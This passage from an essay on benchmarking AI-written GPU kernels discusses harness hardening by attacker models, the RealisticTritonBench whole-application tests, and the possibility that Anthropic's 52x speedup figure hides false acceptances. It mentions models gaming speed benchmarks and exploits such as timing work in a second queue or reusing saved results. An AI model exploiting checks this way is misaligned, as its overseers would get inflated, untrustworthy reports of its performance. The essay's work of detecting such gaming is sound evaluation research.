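The main danger is that the process stops too early. Zhong and colleagues ran one version in which the attacker couldn't read the harness and tasks didn't share repairs. It ended after two rounds because the attacker found nothing more. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, then succeeded in 61% of its own attacks, the same rate as against the original harness. When the attacker could read the harness and tasks shared repairs, Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 0%. An attacker may therefore find nothing because the harness is secure or because the attacker is weak, and the result alone doesn't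 show which.

Some tasks cannot be fixed by writing better tests in the same environment. One command-line task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, secure overwriting and ordinary deletion leave the same visible traces, so no test there can distinguish them.

### Measuring the whole application

Another approach is to put the candidate into the program that will use it and measure that program. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 31 tasks built from changes that developers had already merged into open-source AI software, such as PyTorch and vLLM, a program for running language models. A model writes the kernel from a description. The harness inserts the kernel into the original software, runs the unit tests, and where possible measures how accurately a language model answers questions and how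 quickly it produces text.

The baseline is the developers' own merged code, which is much harder to beat than plain PyTorch. A kernel succeeds if it does as well as that code on the unit tests, doesn't lower the language model's accuracy, and keeps the time to the first token and the time for each later token within about 2% of the baseline.

Five models made 155 attempts in total. The kernel passed every unit test in 67 of them, but only 29 attempts succeeded overall. A correct kernel also fails if it is noticeably slower than expert code, so the gap between 67 and 29 is not a count of exploits. On average, the kernels that passed every unit test produced the first fragment at 1.06x the speed of the developers' code and later fragments at 0.96x.

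One failure would have been very hard to find by testing the kernel alone. The developers' kernel added its partial results in a fixed order. The generated kernel computed them in parallel and added each one as it arrived, so the rounding varied from run to run. It also rounded to a different number format. Each error was tiny, and the kernel passed its unit tests. But the language model called the kernel in dozens of layers for thousands of steps, and the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell.

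Whether such an error matters depends on the application, so no fixed tolerance for the kernel could settle it. The same is true of the argument over lower precision.

Huang and colleagues also argue that their design defeats the known exploits. A separate program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the answer, so work in a second queue is either included in the measured time or finishes too late and spoils the output. Saved results soon become wrong because the inputs keep changing. This reasoning is convincing, but it rests only on the design. Letting a strong model attack the benchmark, as Zhong and colleagues did with theirs, would test it.

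The method takes a lot of manual work. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 proposed changes by hand to get 31 usable tasks. Running a whole application is also too slow for scoring thousands of candidates during a search, so it is better suited to a final check.

It can also be insensitive. Suppose a kernel takes up 5% of an application's running time. Making it 1.2x faster speeds up the application by 0.8%, which is less than the roughly 1% variation between runs. The kernel could also take 40% longer than the original and still pass the speed threshold.

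Someone still has to look at surprising results. GPT-5.4's kernels for optimization tasks averaged 1.81x on the time to the first fragment, while every other model's average was close to 1x. At most six kernels contributed to GPT-5.4's figure. Huang and colleagues attribute its high overall average to its small number of correct kernels. That explains how one result could move the average, but not how a kernel could beat expert code by so much.

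### Published code and unpublished speedups

Outsiders found Sakana's error because the company had put its kernels online. They could not have found the memory bug from the speedups alone.

AI companies also report speedups from internal tests. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

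Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers should not take it for a real-world training speedup. It recommends comparing models with each other instead. That does remove one problem, because the baseline cancels:

52 ÷ 3 = (starting time ÷ new time) ÷ (starting time ÷ old time) = old time ÷ new time ≈ 17

If both figures are right, Mythos Preview's program ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. But comparing the two figures doesn't correct for false acceptances. If Mythos Preview had found a fault in the checks that Opus 4 missed, the fault would have inflated the 52x speedup but not the 3x one.

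There is no evidence that this happened. The starting code may have been slow, and Anthropic's engineers may have read every winning program. Outsiders can't tell, because the article doesn't include the starting code, the checks or the winning programs. Like Google's figure for its data centres, the 52x figure is a plausible report by a company about its own product.

Outsiders can re-run a different Anthropic test, which Hume designed for hiring. Its simulated machine counts clock cycles, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's hardware. After many hours, Claude Opus 4 got the program down to 2,164 cycles. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 1,363 with an improved setup, making its program about 1.6x as fast. When Hume wrote, the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved. These results neither confirm nor refute the 52x, since the task and the time the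 models had were different.

The public task in the RE-Bench experiment is closer to Anthropic's, because it also asks a model to speed up training code. An outsider could run it, see the model game it, and report it. Anthropic could open its own figure to the same scrutiny by publishing the task and the winning programs. Later models might then learn the solutions in training, which would make comparisons between old and new models unfair. To avoid this, Anthropic could publish the task only after retiring it, as it did with the hiring test, or let an outside group re-run the winning programs in private.
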